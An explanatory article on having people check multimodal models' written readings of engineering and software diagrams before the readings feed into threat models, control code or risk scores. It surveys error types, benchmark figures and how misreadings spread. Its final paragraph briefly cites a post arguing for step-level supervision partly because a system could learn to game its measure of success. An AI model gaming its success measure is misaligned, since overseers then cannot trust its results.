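# Human review of language models' readings of technical diagrams before the readings are used

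## What is checked, and at what point

A multimodal model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. Given a technical diagram, such as a drawing of a chemical plant or a software system, it can write out what the diagram shows. Later steps can turn that text into control code, a list of security threats or a risk score. In human review, a person compares the model's text with the drawing and corrects the text before any later step uses it. The review happens at this point because models still misread diagrams, more often in the lines than in the symbols, and a later step that receives only the text cannot detect the errors.

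### What a technical diagram encodes

*A review of deep learning methods for digitisation of complex documents* (Jamieson, Moreno-García and Elyan, 2024) sorts the contents of an engineering diagram into symbols, text and connectors, which are the lines that link symbols. An engineer reads the same diagram more abstractly, taking a symbol with its label as a component and a line or arrow joining two components as a connection. Together, the components and connections form a graph in the mathematical sense. *Knossos and Ariadne* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes reading a diagram as recovering the graph G = (V, E) from an image I, where V is the set of components and E is the collection of connections.

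The content includes the direction of each connection. Connections are ordered pairs (s, t) with the source first, so an arrow from a tank to a pump is a different item from one in the opposite direction. Guo and colleagues record a line without an arrowhead as two connections, one each way. They also allow several connections between the same two components, because a drawing's legend may give different meanings to different line styles, such as solid and dashed.

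Many diagrams also group their components. *Benchmarking and Evaluating VLMs for Software Architecture Diagram Understanding* (Ouyang, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "cluster" for a box or circle that encloses related components and marks an environment, a region or a service domain. Someone copying a diagram could get every arrow right and still put a component on the wrong side of a box's boundary.

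OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, says in its *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* that even the simplest plant drawing gives flow rates, temperatures and pressures where they are needed for clarity, and that a process flow diagram adds details such as valves, pump capacities and the main parts of control loops.

A piping and instrumentation diagram (P&ID) is a detailed working drawing of a process plant that shows the equipment, the pipes, and the sensors and controllers that run the process. Some of its lines represent pipes, and others represent signals between instruments. *Transforming Engineering Diagrams* (Stürmer, Graumann and Koch, 2024) notes that engineers use P&IDs in planning, operation and maintenance. The drawings are dense, with an average of 180 symbols each in one set of real P&IDs cited by Jamieson and colleagues.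 US federal regulations list P&IDs among the equipment information required for process safety (eCFR).

Software engineers use a sparser diagram, the data flow diagram, to show a system's parts and the data that moves between them. Its most basic form has four types of element, which *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) lists as external entities, processes, data stores and data flows. The notation dates from the 1970s. A fifth element, the trust boundary, was added later, and the Shostack + Friends Blog, a security blog, treats that addition as critical. A trust boundary separates areas of a system that deserve different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a private network. Analysts usually draw it as a dashed or dotted outline.

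### Why so many diagrams exist only as pictures

Engineers now make most such drawings in design software, which stores components and connections as data. Models are needed to read the drawings because this data is often unavailable. Stürmer and colleagues point to a large stock of old plans in non-digital form and say that companies often exchange even new ones as rendered images or PDF files. *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs* (Zhu, Duong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a substantial fraction of industrial P&IDs survives only on paper or as raster images (grids of coloured dots), which different firms produced over decades to different drafting standards. A raster file stores a pipe as a row of dark dots, with no record of which pump it leaves or which tank it enters.

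Age makes diagrams harder to read, since people from several disciplines may have written on the same sheet over the years. Newer diagrams, such as those of software, can also be hard to read. Ouyang and colleagues collected 1,044 software diagrams for their test set and discarded 157 for low resolution and 64 for unreadable text, in addition to duplicates.

Traditionally, a specialist studies the drawing and types out its contents. Jamieson and colleagues describe manual analysis as slow and prone to human error, which is the main reason to give the job to a model. Reviewing the model's text is a version of the same tedious work, so the review may have the same problems.

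### A small example

For example, a web service's data flow diagram might have six components: a browser, a gateway that receives requests from outside, an application server, a database, an administrator's laptop and an external backup store. Five connections join them. A dashed trust boundary encloses the gateway, the application server and the database.

| Connection | Crosses the trust boundary? |
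|---|---|
| Browser → gateway | Yes |
| Gateway → application server | No |
| Application server → database | No |
| Administrator's laptop → application server | Yes |
| Database → external backup store | Yes |

The last column matters to a security analyst because, according to Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling*, calls across a trust boundary often need authentication and authorisation, and the receiving side may have to treat the incoming data as untrusted.

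A *reading* is the model's written interpretation of a diagram, in a form that a person can inspect and correct. For this drawing, a complete reading would contain six names, five ordered pairs and a note of which three components the boundary encloses. Other writers call this an intermediate representation. *Sketch2Simulation* (2026) also uses that term, and describes a system that stores its reading of a process diagram as JSON, a plain-text format for structured data.

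A *later output* is anything that a subsequent step makes from the reading, most obviously a threat model in this case. According to *Auspex* (Crossman, Plummer and colleagues, 2025), a threat model typically contains a description of the system, a list of potential threats to it and a matching list of mitigations (countermeasures). A common way to list the threats is to check whether any of six standard categories of attack applies to each element of the data flow diagram, but an element missing from the reading is never checked.

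An *omission* is something in the drawing that is missing from the reading, and an *invention* is something the reading adds. Suppose the model reports all six components but connects the laptop to the gateway instead of the application server. The reading has one omission (laptop → application server) and one invention (laptop → gateway). It still lists five connections, so a reviewer who only counted them would find nothing wrong. A reversed arrow, such as data flowing from the backup store to the database instead of the other way, is also one omission and one invention.

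Ouyang and colleagues score model answers with an equivalent pair of measures, missing and spurious elements. If G is the set of correct items and P is the set the model returned, the omissions are G \ P (items in G but not in P) and the inventions are P \ G. Each of these two differences has one member in the laptop case.

Both definitions compare the reading with the drawing as it stands, even where the drawing is questionable. Edinburgh Napier University teaches students that every data flow must run to or from a process. By that rule, the arrow from the database to the backup store is a drafting fault, since both ends are stores. A model applying the rule might add a "backup service" between them. The resulting diagram would follow the rule and might describe the actual service more accurately, but the backup service would still be an invention. The right course is to keep the reading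 faithful to the drawing and raise the apparent fault with the drawing's owner.

### The three-step pipeline

With those terms in place, the arrangement is short to describe.

1. The multimodal model receives the image and writes a reading.
2. A person sets the reading beside the drawing, looks for omissions and inventions, and corrects the text.
3. The later steps take the corrected reading as their input and produce the control code, threat model or risk score.

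Researchers call designs of this sort "human-in-the-loop". *Large Language Models for Software Engineering Diagrams* (2026), a review of the field, reserves the term for workflows in which human participation is explicit and required, such as validating or revising an intermediate product before the task is complete. Step 2 is therefore a check only if the pipeline waits for someone to do it, because a busy user can skip an optional edit. Plenty of software makes editing the model's text optional, as Crossman and colleagues' system does at each stage.

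The check compares the reading only with the drawing, so it cannot establish that the drawing matches the plant or software as built. If an engineer moved a pipe ten years ago and nobody updated the drawing, a perfect reading will still show the pipe in its old position. Tufts University advises threat modellers to compare the diagram with the actual system as well, starting with the diagram.

### Two ways of doing without the check

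The simplest alternative is to omit human review. *ASTRIDE* (2025) describes a security platform of this kind, in which a group of specially trained models takes an image of a system and directly returns threats, severity levels and mitigations. Such a design may not produce a separate reading for a person to inspect.

There is a serious case for using the readings without human review. Speed is much of the reason for using models. Crossman and colleagues report that their system produces a threat model in minutes, where a manual process takes weeks or months. Models are also improving, and Zhu and colleagues name fully automated, trustworthy pipelines as a goal for future work. But the improvement is uneven. When Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on computer-generated diagrams, it scored 96.8% on components but only 81.1% on connections, on a measure that penalises both missed and invented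 items.

The other alternative is for a person to review the finished threat model or control code instead of the reading. The reviewer then examines what people will use, and can catch faults that later steps introduced as well as those that came from the reading. Experts are also used to judging results of this kind. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) notes that researchers have typically validated threat modelling methods by human comparison, for instance by setting a method's results against those of a panel of experts.

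The end-stage reviewer can't see the misreading directly. Suppose the model had dropped the laptop's connection from the example. The resulting threat model might list a dozen sound threats to the browser, the gateway and the database but omit an attacker who steals the administrator's laptop. To find the gap, the reviewer would have to think of the laptop unprompted or go back to the drawing, which is the check that the pipeline skipped. In the reading itself, the same error would be one missing line in a list that should have five. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* similarly warns people who draw these diagrams themselves that they risk deploying a system with vulnerabilities if they fail to account for all its parts.

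In the final output, details the model invented are easier to spot than details it omitted, because they tend to produce something visible, such as a threat to a connection that does not exist. Even then, the reviewer may delete the threat but leave the false connection in the reading, where the next output will use it.

The final review is still necessary because a correct reading can lead to bad control code if the step that writes the code is faulty. According to O'Reilly's *Automated Threat Modeling*, an automated analysis needs both a good description of the system and correct rules for processing it. Checking the reading addresses only the description.

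### What the check has to earn

Anyone setting up a pipeline that uses a model's readings of diagrams has to decide when the benefit of human review justifies the time and effort it takes. The benefit is roughly the number of errors in the reading, times the share that the reviewer finds, times the average harm each would have done in later outputs. Any of these factors can be close to zero. Review adds only delay if the reviewer finds no errors, or corrects only labels that no later step uses.

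Review mainly requires skilled time, and larger drawings need more of it. The web service has eleven components and connections to compare, plus the boundary. The smaller of the two plant drawings in Zhu and colleagues' study has 38 components and 53 connections, and the larger has 174 items in all. The time needed to write a reading by hand gives a rough upper figure. Ouyang and colleagues spent about 160 person-hours annotating their 154 diagrams, or a little over an hour per diagram, with an average of twelve components and twelve connections in each. Correcting a decent draft should take less time, though how much less depends on how many errors it contains and how easily the reviewer can match each line of text to a mark on the sheet.

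An hour is short compared with the weeks that a manual threat model can take. But an hour per drawing is a lot for a firm that has ten thousand old plant drawings to convert and wants most of them only for a searchable archive.

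## What models get wrong when they read a diagram

Reviewers can use their time better if they know where models tend to fail. Current models copy printed text well and find most components, but they make more mistakes with lines, with groupings and with symbols not explained on the sheet. They also add details that are typical of such diagrams but missing from the one they are reading.

### Labels and components

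Models misread labels when the characters are small, faint or blurred. Old paper drawings lose detail when they are scanned, and photographs can also be hard to read. Nadeem, Shangari and colleagues (2026) collected 545 hand-drawn technical diagrams for *TechING* and warn that such images may have blur or glare. One wrong digit can turn pump P-103 into P-108, which may be a real pump elsewhere in the plant.

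On clean prints, the best models now make few such errors. *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could rebuild printed bridge and tunnel drawings as editable files. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 91.7% on text and 94.6% on dimensions. The scoring required every digit to match but allowed small differences in wording. Both figures are F1 scores, the usual measure in this field. F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of the model's items that are correct, and recall R is the share of the correct items that the model found. Invented items lower P, while omitted items lower R.

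A model can also copy a number correctly and attach it to the wrong object. Zheng and colleagues wrote 1,800 questions about single sheets to test for this, and each wrong answer option ties a printed value to something it does not describe. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 95.7% of the questions that needed a table lookup, but 87.0% of those that depended on knowing which items a count covers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, the figures were 87.2% and 62.8%. A reviewer who only searches the sheet for the number will find it and may wrongly approve the reading.

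Models tend to omit components where symbols are crowded or repeated. *VLM-CAD* (2026), a study that tested models on 122 visually noisy circuit schematics, lists miscounted parallel transistors among the common errors. Developers often cut large sheets into pieces so that small symbols stay legible, but a symbol near a cut may then appear in two pieces. Unless the duplicates are merged, the reading will include a component that isn't in the drawing. Stürmer and colleagues, who used a trained detector instead of a language model, cut their drawings into overlapping pieces and had to merge the duplicates afterwards.

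Errors in identifying components also cause errors in connections. Stürmer and colleagues point out that when a model misses a component, it also misses that component's connections, and a false component can bring false connections. Guo and colleagues measured the effect on real-world diagrams by giving the same trained model several lists of components and asking it for the connections. It scored 67.3% with the best model-produced list and 78.2% with a correct list.

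### Connections and their direction

Two wires that cross on a circuit diagram are usually joined only if a small dot marks the crossing. Minz, in *Enhancing circuit diagram understanding via near sight correction using VLMs*, explains that a model has to combine junctions, terminals and crossings from distant parts of the image, but current models focus on prominent local features. In the *VLM-CAD* tests of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and two other general-purpose models, a common error was reading a crossing as a junction.

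One misread crossing can produce several errors in the reading. Suppose one wire joins A to B, and a second wire crosses it and joins C to D. A model that reads the crossing as a junction links all four components, which adds four false pairs (A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D). A model that switches wires at the crossing might report A–D and C–B instead. That reading leaves out two real connections and adds two false ones, but it still has the right number of wires.

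Minz and his colleagues at Hitachi tested a remedy that follows from this explanation. They labelled the junctions, terminals and non-joining crossings on each image before giving it to a model, and the share of circuits with every connection correct rose substantially. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, so the gain may be smaller with current models.

Long lines and crowded diagrams can also cause errors. In Hitachi's *Accurate drawing connectivity analysis with LVLMs* (2026), an interview with two of the company's researchers, one says that even a model trained on drawings may fail to follow a long line, and suggests colouring such lines to make them stand out. On Guo and colleagues' computer-generated diagrams, GPT-5.6's score on connections was 94.4% for simple diagrams and 76.8% for difficult ones, which generally had more components and intersecting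 lines.

A model can also report a connection to the right component but at the wrong point. *Towards Reliable AI-Assisted Analog Design* (2026) describes GPT-4o's attempt to transcribe a circuit with eleven transistors. In the drawing, the two input signals go to the gates (the control terminals) of two transistors, but the model connected them to the same transistors' drains.

Models reverse connections when they misread or miss an arrowhead. On a plant drawing, a reversed signal line could show a valve sending measurements to a sensor. A Hitachi announcement lists arrow direction among the features that AI often fails to recognise when a paper drawing has deteriorated in conversion. On clean images, direction seems to cause little extra trouble. Guo and colleagues compared route maps with one-way, two-way and mixed connections, and GPT-5.6 scored between 86% and 87% on all three. But they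 had removed images with unclear elements, so reviewers of old scans can expect more reversed arrows than this result suggests.

### Boundaries and legends

To tell whether a component is inside or outside a boundary, a model has to follow the whole outline, which may be dashed or run close to other lines. In the web service example, a model might put the external backup store inside the trust boundary. The reading would then fail to show that data leaves the trusted area on its way to the store.

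Direct measurements of this error are scarce, but two studies of related tasks suggest that grouping components is harder than finding them. In *Case Study*, Bailo, Buonora and colleagues (2025) built a system to digitise documents for Italian gas plants. It identified 93% of components correctly but was only about 80% accurate when arranging them into the plant's sections and lines. Zheng and colleagues checked whether models put each redrawn item on the correct layer, a named group such as "reinforcement" or "dimensions" in the original file. Of the points that GPT-6 Astra placed correctly on the page, only 62% were on the correct layer. Neither result applies directly to trust boundaries. Bailo and colleagues grouped components by function, and the models in Zheng and colleagues' study had to infer layers from what each item depicted, because a print does not show them.

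Some symbols can't be understood without a legend, which is often on a separate sheet. Shteriyanov, Dzhusupova and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing OCR-based Engineering Diagram Analysis by Integrating Diverse External Legends with VLMs*, studied P&IDs at McDermott, an engineering contractor. To keep those drawings readable, engineers use a simplified symbol that shows only some of the instruments in an assembly, and the legend shows the rest. A model given only the drawing can't list the rest. The researchers used a multimodal model to read the legends and conventional text recognition to read the drawings. Across three projects with different legend formats, 99.68% of the instruments listed were correct, but the lists included only 95.91% of the instruments that should have been there.

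A model can also confuse two similar symbols when it has no legend. The circuit that GPT-4o transcribed has seven PMOS transistors and four NMOS transistors, and many drawing styles distinguish the two types only by a small circle or the direction of an arrow. GPT-4o reported three PMOS and eight NMOS, which still add up to the correct total of eleven.

### Details supplied from habit

Any of the errors above can occur because a model reports what diagrams of a given type usually contain, whether or not the one it is reading does. Hitachi's researchers found that multimodal models often gave wrong answers even to simple questions, such as whether A connects to B. They first blamed the difficulty of recognising drawings as images, but further tests pointed to expectations learned in training, for example that flowcharts run from top to bottom or that a network's hub must be where the wires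 meet. A model with such expectations is most likely to fail where a drawing is unusual, such as a flowchart with an arrow that returns to an earlier step.

An experiment on circuit diagrams gives stronger evidence. In *From Mirage to Grounding*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models nearly 170 diagrams, each with a short header naming the circuit's inputs and outputs, and asked for code that describes the circuit. They then replaced the diagrams with blank images and kept the headers. Claude Opus 4.6 produced working code for 52.7% of the circuits with the diagram and 63.5% without it. GPT-5.4 did so for 45.5% with the diagram and 47.9% without it. In one header, the outputs were named "sum" and "cout" (carry out), which is enough to identify a standard adding circuit.

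Yang and colleagues removed these clues by replacing the meaningful names in both the diagram and the header with neutral placeholders. With the diagram available, GPT-5.4 fell to 24.6% and Opus 4.6 to 11.4%. GPT-5.4 must have taken something from the image, because it scored only 6.6% with a blank one. Opus 4.6 still did slightly better without the diagram, at 15.0%. These scores show that a plausible result is weak evidence that the model used the diagram. The study scored finished code, so it did not measure how many errors a written reading would have contained.

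When a model reports what diagrams usually show instead of what is drawn, the error is hard for a reviewer to notice, because an experienced engineer often expects the usual arrangement. If most pumps of a certain kind have a check valve after them, a reading that adds a valve missing from the diagram will look right to a reviewer who does not go back to the sheet.

Hitachi tried to correct the habit with more training, using about 80,000 circuit diagrams, each paired with a description of its connections in Mermaid, a notation for writing diagrams as text. Hitachi's researchers reported that accuracy on connections rose from about 20% to about 80%. In a separate announcement, the company reported an improvement of about 220%, measured by F1. A rise from 20% to 80% would be a 300% improvement, so the two statements may describe different tests.

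The researchers then divided each drawing among several AI agents that examined particular connections, and had another agent look more closely wherever the answers conflicted. This system misses far fewer connections, but it still sometimes reports lines that are not in the drawing.

### One step or two on plant drawings

Zhu and colleagues tested whether a model reads P&IDs better if it finds the components before working out the connections. They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro on two drawings, each cut into eight slices. One drawing had 38 components and 53 connections, and the other had 73 components and 101 connections. In the one-step method, the model received the slices with a single request for all components and connections. In the two-step method, one instance of the model listed only the tags, the printed codes that identify equipment and instruments. A second instance received that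 list and worked out the connections.

Zhu and colleagues also varied the background information. Some one-step runs included a short overview of the process. The fullest version of the two-step method included the overview and a document of design rules, which covered how engineers name equipment and how they usually connect it and arrange control loops. The researchers ran each version ten times with the same prompts and compared the results with a graph they had built by hand.

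Besides the share of correct items, they calculated a structural distance, which they call "simple distance":

D = |V_missing| + |V_extra| + |E_missing| + |E_extra| + |E_type|

V and E are again the components and connections, and the last term counts connections of the wrong type, such as a pipe recorded as a signal line. A perfect reading has a distance of 0. The misread laptop connection in the web service example gives a distance of 2. The distance roughly shows how many corrections a reading needs, but not how much harm each error could do, since every error counts as one.

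The table gives the average over ten runs, with the standard deviation for the distance.

| | One step | One step, with overview | Two steps | Two steps, with overview and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Smaller drawing** | | | | |
| Components correct | 86.3% | 87.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Connections correct | 55.6% | 60.0% | 50.2% | 80.6% |
| All items correct | 68.6% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 88.8% |
| Structural distance | 45.6 ± 6.5 | 41.0 ± 6.7 | 51.8 ± 4.0 | 24.0 ± 4.7 |
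| **Larger drawing** | | | | |
| Components correct | 78.4% | 78.2% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Connections correct | 58.9% | 66.6% | 37.8% | 74.1% |
| All items correct | 67.3% | 71.8% | 64.7% | 85.2% |
| Structural distance | 68.2 ± 12.6 | 59.7 ± 10.9 | 116.6 ± 8.2 | 48.3 ± 10.2 |

The two-step method with rules gave the best results on both drawings, but in the second step the model works without the drawing and infers connections from the tags and any background information it is given. Suppose the list contains a level transmitter LT-204, a controller LIC-204 and a valve LV-204. The model will probably connect them because they share a number and fit the usual design of a control loop. On a conventional plant, that will often be right. But if the designer sent the controller's signal to a different valve, the connection to LV-204 will look just as reasonable, even though the drawing doesn't show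 it.

The second step depends heavily on the design rules. Without them, on the larger drawing, the two-step method got 37.8% of connections right, against 58.9% for the one-step method. Zhu and colleagues did not test the one-step method with the rules, so their results don't show whether splitting the task helps once the model has them. Guo and colleagues found that a similar split lowered GPT-5.6's score on connections from 81.1% to 77.1%, even though their second step can see the image.

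On the larger drawing, the fullest version, with two steps and the rules, also cut omissions by more than half but roughly doubled the number of extra or mistyped items. The plain one-step method failed to get about 57 of the 174 items right, and its structural distance of 68 leaves about 11 errors that must be extra or mistyped items. The fullest version got about 26 items wrong, and its distance of 48 leaves about 22 extra or mistyped ones. These are estimates, partly because the paper is inconsistent about the larger drawing, describing a flue gas desulfurisation plant but labelling the results "Slime & Offgas Plant".

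Two drawings are a small sample, and both use consistent naming, which suits a method that relies on tags. Tags in older drawings from several firms would probably be less consistent, and so less useful for the second step.

### How accurate the newest models are

Models have become much better at reading connections. *FlowExtract* (2026) cites an evaluation on 13,858 flowcharts in which GPT-4V and other models of its generation all scored below 30% F1 on connections. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 score much higher in the tests by Guo and colleagues, although the diagrams differ, so the scores are not directly comparable. Both models score about 97% on components in the computer-generated diagrams, but their F1 scores on connections are lower and depend heavily on the type of diagram.

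| Diagrams | GPT-5.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated workflows | 80.5% | 85.6% |
| Generated networks | 91.0% | 51.1% |
| Generated circuits | 77.0% | 56.9% |
| Average of all six generated types | 81.1% | 70.4% |
| Real-world, web-style | 80.3% | 81.2% |
| Real-world, network-style | 68.7% | 51.8% |

A model's average score is therefore a poor guide to how well it will read a particular kind of drawing, even if the model was trained for the task. Guo and colleagues trained a small model on their generated diagrams. It scored 91.6% on new diagrams from the same generator, well above GPT-5.6, but only 53.2% on the real network-style diagrams. Hitachi's 80% score might also drop on drawings unlike those in its training set.

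GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 93% to 95% of the questions that Zheng and colleagues asked about single sheets and whole sets of civil engineering drawings, while GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 69% to 76%. Each question had six options, up to four of them correct, and the model had to choose all the correct options and no others. The tests used clean prints, and the researchers left scanned and marked-up drawings for future work.

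Answering questions is also easier than producing a full reading. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answered fewer of the single-sheet questions than GPT-5.6 Sol (60.4% against 72.2%) but scored much higher at rebuilding a page (81.3% against 59.8%). Zheng and colleagues suggest that the rankings differ because a question needs one fact, while a rebuilt file needs every item on the page. A test in which the model writes out the whole drawing is therefore a better guide to the errors a reviewer will face.

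Models do worse on some older material. *Enginuity* (2026) tested them on figures from US military service manuals. They located between 61% and 87% of the components and scored between 2.6 and 3.2 out of 5 on 60 questions that required reasoning about the diagrams. Nadeem and colleagues tested models on several common types of software diagram, but those models, such as Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o mini, are too small or too old to show what the newest ones can do.

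### Why a high score still leaves errors on most sheets

Even high accuracy per element can leave most sheets with at least one error. If each element has a probability p of being correct, and errors are independent, the probability that all n elements on a sheet are correct is pⁿ. At 99% accuracy, a sheet of 300 elements has a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of being free of errors, and the average sheet of that size would have three. Such sheets are not unusual, since the real P&IDs mentioned earlier averaged 180 symbols each, not counting connections.

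The next table shows the expected share of sheets without errors for diagrams of different sizes. The smallest size is the average for software diagrams in the set Ouyang and colleagues annotated, and the middle two are those of the plant drawings Zhu and colleagues used.

| Elements on the sheet | 95% accuracy per element | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 29% | 79% | 98% |
| 91 | 1% | 40% | 91% |
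| 174 | less than 0.1% | 17% | 84% |
| 300 | less than 0.1% | 5% | 74% |

For 95% of 300-element sheets to be free of errors, a model would need to read about 99.98% of elements correctly, which is roughly one error in 5,850. The best method in the study by Zhu and colleagues left an average of 24 discrepancies on the smaller drawing and 48 on the larger one.

Real errors are not fully independent. When a model misses a component, it also misses several connections, and a poor scan can make one corner of a sheet hard to read while the rest stays legible. For the same average accuracy, this clustering means that more sheets have no errors than the table shows, and the other sheets have more errors each.

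## How a misreading spreads into later outputs

A reading with three errors can lead to a threat model or control program with many more, because later steps use the same component or connection repeatedly. Some of these faults are easy to see in the finished output, but others are not visible there, and they are the main reason to check the reading itself.

### One connection, many later items

The STRIDE method of threat modelling is named after the initials of six standard categories of attack: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* explains that the method maps each type of element in a data flow diagram to the categories that apply to it. In the common version of this mapping, tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to a data flow.

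The earlier misreading connects the administrator's laptop to the gateway instead of the application server. The analysis loses three checks on the real connection and gains three on a connection that doesn't exist, so one misread line produces six faults. If the pipeline also calculates risk, the error affects that calculation too. In the drawing, the laptop's traffic bypasses the gateway, but in the reading it all passes through the gateway. If the risk model is set up to treat the gateway as stopping nine attacks in ten, its estimate of the chance of a successful attack from the laptop will be a tenth of the correct value.

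Huang, Poskitt and Shar (2026), in *From Incomplete Architecture to Quantified Risk*, describe ASTRAL, a tool for assessing the security of systems that combine software with physical equipment. A multimodal model turns images of the system into a written description, and further prompts use that description to produce a threat model and a set of attack paths. The tool combines these into a Bayesian network, which calculates the probabilities of linked events, and uses the network to score risks and select countermeasures. A connection missing from the description will probably be missing from every later output. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the risk estimates depend on the quality and completeness of the diagrams users supply.

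Giving later steps the drawing as well as the reading may not solve the problem. *MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,992 six-turn conversations about images. In the third turn, the user introduced a false claim about the image. Accuracy fell sharply over the next few answers and recovered significantly in the last turn, when the user told the models to look closely at the image again. The researchers conclude that the models still had the visual evidence but gave more weight to the accumulated text. They designed the conversations to mislead, so the effect may be weaker when a pipeline contains an accidental error.

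Some misreadings don't spread at all. A wrong pipe diameter, for example, has no effect on a step that uses only the connections.

### Omissions leave nothing to object to

Suppose the model leaves out the external backup store and the arrow from the database to it. Every entry in the resulting threat list may be correct, but none will cover the backups, so a reviewer reading the list will find no entry to object to.

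Reviewing the threat list more carefully would not reveal the misreading. Suppose a second service is the same as the first except that it really has no backup store. The correct reading of the second service is identical to the faulty reading of the first, so later steps will produce the same threat list for both, apart from random variation. That list is right for the second service, so a reviewer cannot tell from the list alone that it is wrong for the first.

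The reviewer can still use outside knowledge. An experienced analyst knows that most databases have backups, for example, and might ask where this one keeps them. Such knowledge helps with parts that nearly every system has, but much less with unusual ones, such as a connection that a supplier uses for maintenance. Models are also more likely to misread unusual parts, so the model and the reviewer may well miss the same things.

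Automatic rules can find some omissions. If the model drops the arrow but keeps the backup store, the store has no connections, and a rule that flags isolated components will catch the omission. If the model drops the store too, the rest of the graph looks normal, so the rule has nothing to flag. *Rule-based autocorrection of Piping and Instrumentation Diagrams (P&IDs) on graphs* (2025) describes methods that search plant diagrams for abnormal patterns and correct them, and it criticises earlier work for not accounting for missing components.

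### Sound code with the wrong signals

Later steps can also make a misreading harder to notice by turning it into fluent text or tidy code. In *LLM-based Control Code Generation using Image Recognition*, Koziolek and Koziolek (2023) gave three plant drawings to GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and asked it to write control code. Newer models read connections much better, so the study is now more useful for showing how errors spread than how common they are.

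One drawing shows a chemical plant owned by Eastman, with three distillation columns and 14 control points. GPT-4V found all 14. The researchers then asked it to identify the cascade schemes, in which one controller's output becomes another controller's input. Finding them requires following the dashed lines between controllers. GPT-4V reported four schemes, only one of which was real, and missed four others, for a precision of 25%, a recall of 20% and an F1 score of 22%.

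Koziolek and Koziolek corrected this answer before asking for any code. They told GPT-4V, for instance, that temperature controller TC-1 and flow controller FC-5 form a cascade. The model then wrote 46 lines of code for that pair. The code compiled and met the minimum functional requirements in a simulation. The researchers had in effect reviewed the reading, although they had not set out to test whether such a review helps.

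They made no such correction before requesting code for the second drawing, a reference example from DEXPI, an association that develops data standards for the process industry. GPT-4V wrote 38 lines of code for pressure controller PICSA 4712.02. The control logic was simple and correct, but the input and output references were all wrong. The code used a signal called PV_4712_01, which does not appear on the drawing, as its input and the tag of a nearby flow orifice, 4750.03, which has no connection to the controller, as its output. The correct output was PV 4712.02. The dashed line leading there crosses another belonging to a temperature controller also numbered 4750.03, so the model may have followed the wrong line after the crossing.

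A compiler can't detect this kind of fault. It checks that the code follows the language's grammar, that the program declares every name it uses, and that the types match, so that a number does not go where a true-or-false value belongs. If an engineer renamed PV_4712_01 throughout the program, the compiler would accept or reject the code as before. Only the drawing shows which signal the controller should use, and the compiler doesn't have it. Koziolek and Koziolek don't report compiling these 38 lines, but wrong references of the right type would not have stopped the code from compiling.

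A basic simulation can miss the fault too. A tester who enters pressure values for PV_4712_01 will see the controller respond properly, even though no sensor in the plant supplies that signal.

In the third drawing, of a butane cooling system, GPT-4V proposed 13 interlocks for one vessel. An interlock is an automatic safety action, such as stopping a pump when a tank is too full. The researchers point out that the plant lacks the sensors they would need. The model still wrote code for the interlocks, with plausible limits.

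Models can write control logic well when they start from good text. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025), a study from the automation company ABB, gave GPT-5 human-reviewed written descriptions of 65 plant sections. GPT-5 chose the right control strategy every time and got 98.6% of the connections for those strategies right. This supports the idea that correcting the reading removes much of the problem. But GPT-5 is also much newer than GPT-4V, so the two studies can't show how much of the improvement came from the better input.

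### When people correct the middle step

Researchers have measured the benefit of correcting a middle step in image classification. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a classifier into two functions. The function g turns an image x into values for a set of named concepts, and f turns those values into a prediction:

ŷ = f(g(x))

Because f receives only the concepts, a person can overwrite a wrong value and recompute the prediction.

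In one test, the model graded arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint. Replacing two of the ten with their true values cut the root mean square error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. In another test, the model identified 200 species of bird from 112 attributes such as wing colour. Accuracy improved there too, but not by much until the researchers had corrected several groups of attributes. They took the corrections from existing labels, so the results assume a reviewer who always knows the right value.

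Corrections do not always help. In one version of the x-ray model, the training put so much weight on the final grade that the concept values no longer matched their names well, and correcting them increased the error slightly. Koh and colleagues also warn against giving f the image as well as the concepts, because f might then infer the same concept from the image and rely less on the corrected value. A diagram pipeline has the same weakness if its later steps receive both the corrected reading and the drawing, since the model that writes the threat list might misread the laptop's connection again.

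The comparison does not hold for omissions. The x-ray model always reports the same ten concepts, so a radiologist sees a value for bone spurs even if that value is wrong. A reading of a diagram has no entry for a connection the model omitted, so the reviewer has to find it on the drawing before correcting the text. Koh and colleagues did not test that step.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) is closer to diagram reading, because its middle step is a written caption. The researchers added one concept to each caption and ran the same text classifier again. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on images from the 20 classes the classifier most often got wrong. But they chose each addition from the concepts linked to the correct class, so they had to know the answer already. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) also reports that accuracy rose steadily as the researchers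 corrected more groups of concepts, again using known labels instead of human reviewers.

Correcting one item does not necessarily correct related ones. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) identifies this weakness in earlier concept models and proposes a design that passes a correction on to related concepts. An ordinary list of connections has the same weakness, so a reviewer who deletes the false line from the laptop to the gateway still has to add the true one to the application server.

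### Judging steps or results

A related debate is whether to train AI models with feedback on their final answers (outcome supervision) or on each step (process supervision). *The spectrum* (2022), a post by Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought, argues for judging the steps when results are unavailable or when a system could learn to game the measure of success. As an example of trust in a process, they say engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan.

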